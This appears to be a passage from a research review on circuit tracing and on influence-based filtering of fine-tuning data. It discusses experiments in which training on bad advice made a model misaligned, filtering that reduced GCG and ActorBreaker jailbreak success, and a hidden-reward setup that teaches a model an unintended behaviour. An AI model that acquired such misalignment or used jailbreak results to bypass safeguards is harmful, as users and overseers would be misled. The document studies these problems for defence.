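Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, go further and try to map the steps between a prompt and an output. They use it on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method removes the curvature instead of estimating it:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from features that are mostly inactive on any one prompt.
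2. They run the original model on a prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and treat them as constants.
3. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, also as constants, so that the combined system gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.
4. They draw a graph of how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and keep only the parts with the most influence on the output.

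Everything between one feature and the next is now multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ the fixed weight from it to feature $t$, the input to $t$ is exactly

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where the sum also includes the token embeddings and the error constants. An input of 3.0 might consist of 2.5 from one feature, 1.0 from another and −0.5 from an error term. Only the threshold that decides whether the feature becomes active is still nonlinear.

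The sum is exact only for the prompt that supplied the constants, as with Golden's linear map. Ameisen and colleagues compare the whole system to a Taylor approximation, which matches the model at one point and diverges from it farther away. When a new token redirects saturated attention, the ordinary gradient predicts only a small part of the shift, and a method that freezes attention predicts none of it.

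### What the graphs leave out

The graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Given a text about Aunt Sally that ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

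The error terms can hide as much as the attention does. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards are often strange in this way. By default the graphs also leave out inactive features, yet the hallucinations the researchers studied depended on the model having switched off features for "can't answer". A graph with no sign of deception or harmful intent is therefore weak evidence that the model had neither.

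### How well interventions agreed

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by removing each feature in turn from the original model and measuring how much later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. However, the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show how often the sign in a graph is wrong.

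Agreement on the size of effects was worse. The researchers made the same changes in the original model and in the linear stand-in, then compared how later activations moved. One layer on, the cosine between the two movements was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, with errors in size growing much faster than errors in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the stand-in freezes the normalisation divisors, which would otherwise limit how far a change can grow.

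These tests also froze the original model's attention, so they can't detect errors from changes in attention, which may be the largest errors. Freezing attention makes part of the agreement automatic. If feature A feeds directly into feature B through fixed weights, suppressing A has to lower B, and Ameisen and colleagues say such direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The tests are therefore useful mainly for checking whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output.

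Suppressing features often changed the model's output as expected. When the model had to add 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made it answer 98, as though it had added two nines. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning suggests 92. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually applied the change over whichever range of layers had the largest effect. The interventions support statements such as "suppressing these features makes this answer less likely while attention stays fixed". Claiming that a different prompt would have prevented the behaviour still requires running the model on that prompt.

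### Retraining without the suspected examples

Blaming a training example needs a more demanding check. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions misaligned. They scored each example by its estimated influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs for each version:

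| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information about what training on each example does. But the model trained without the "most influential" examples still misbehaved 40% of the time, so those examples weren't necessary for the misbehavior. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. As with the similar harmful examples in the chatbot experiment described earlier, each example can matter little because training on the others has the same effect.

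The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between models were lower and sometimes negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

Other studies mix harmful and harmless examples, which makes the task easier. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly perfect precision at finding 250 harmful examples hidden among 4,750 clean ones. This shows that the score can find harmful text, but not that it can predict how a model would behave if trained without that text. Paulo and colleagues tested an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, separated the two almost perfectly, while the influence scores were noticeably less accurate. Yet filtering by influence changed the retrained model's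 behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

*DATE-LM* (2025) retrained models after removing the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe. In one setting, gradient-based selection improved safety more than WildGuard did. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, and removing the highest-scoring examples reduced misalignment in every case. It also tested a gradient-free score, which measures how far an example's activations lie along a direction associated with "evil" behaviour. This score was about 20 times faster and in many settings worked about as well as influence functions. The success of a gradient-based filter therefore does not always show that the gradient was needed.

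### Filtering nearly a million examples

The largest of these tests started from ordinary data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, took Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% that matched most closely, trained four models on the rest, and attacked them with GCG and with ActorBreaker, which works through conversation and uses no gradients. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

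| Model | Attack | All data | Random 20% removed | Gradient-selected 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | GCG | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0 | 41.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GCG | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 2 1B | GCG | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0 | 46.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
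| Llama 3.1 8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7 | 43.7 | 37.7 |

The GCG results alone don't show whether the filtered models were safer or just had less useful gradients. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 3 to 6 points compared with random removal, which is some evidence that the models were safer. Each of the four differences is only about twice its standard error, but all are decreases.

Removing the whole group therefore seems to have made the models somewhat harder to attack, but this doesn't show that any particular example in it was harmful. One removed example, a refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography, seems unlikely to teach bad behaviour. In one maths subset, the filter removed examples with Python error messages at 1.7 times the usual rate. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive and propose testing them by removing only those examples and training again.

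### When gradient size explains the result

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how a gradient score can look successful for the wrong reason. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Nautiyal gave a small Qwen model a hidden bonus for using the nonsense word "QZXBT", so that it would learn to use that word in reply to "frobnitz". In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining without the responses that earned the bonus reduced the behaviour's frequency by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of random responses made no difference, which showed that the responses that earned the bonus caused the behaviour.

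The gradient methods mainly picked out training steps at which the model had learned something, not the behaviour that earned the hidden bonus. Across three training runs, 38% to 42% of the responses they selected had earned the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by the size of the gradient, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best gradient method in two of the three runs. In this form of training, the model learns only from groups of responses with different rewards. The hidden bonus created such differences, so steps where it was earned tended to have large gradients. Among the steps where the model had learned something, every method was close to chance.

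The result comes from one small model and one artificial behaviour. Nautiyal also recorded a single gradient for each training step, so the methods could not separate responses within a step. Recording a gradient for each response gave results that changed from run to run, but the gradient of the nonsense word alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes a similar problem with long unsafe texts, where the many harmless tokens obscure the few that matter.

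Ranking by gradient size takes almost no extra work, so it would be a useful control in other studies. Reddy and colleagues don't include it among the baselines they compare with their filter. The objection applies less to the study of bad advice, because one of its two scores ignores gradient size and worked nearly as well as the other.

### The case for screening

Reddy and colleagues make the best argument that rough estimates are good enough for filtering. They only need to rank the examples, so the scores don't have to match the actual size of each example's effect when it is removed. For this reason, they leave out the curvature correction. They also compute gradients for only the last four blocks of layers in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs, whereas measuring every example's effect exactly would take 939,343 training runs.

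Mistakes also do little damage here. The filter discards about 188,000 examples, so many individual scores can be wrong while the group as a whole is still worse than average. The models mostly kept their general abilities after the removal. Choosing examples by reading them for harmful content did little in the same tests. When a language model chose which 20% to remove, GCG's success rate on Qwen was 47.3%, almost the same as with all the data.

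The argument is sound for deciding what to leave out, because the developer can then train on the filtered data and test the result. It doesn't justify trusting the data that remains, as the bad-advice experiment shows. A filter built with one model also may not suit another. Scores from the small Qwen model worked for Llama and Olmo, but scores in the bad-advice study transferred less well between models. A developer can check whether a filter suits a model by training one version on the filtered data and another on the original data with the same number of examples removed at random, with several runs of each.
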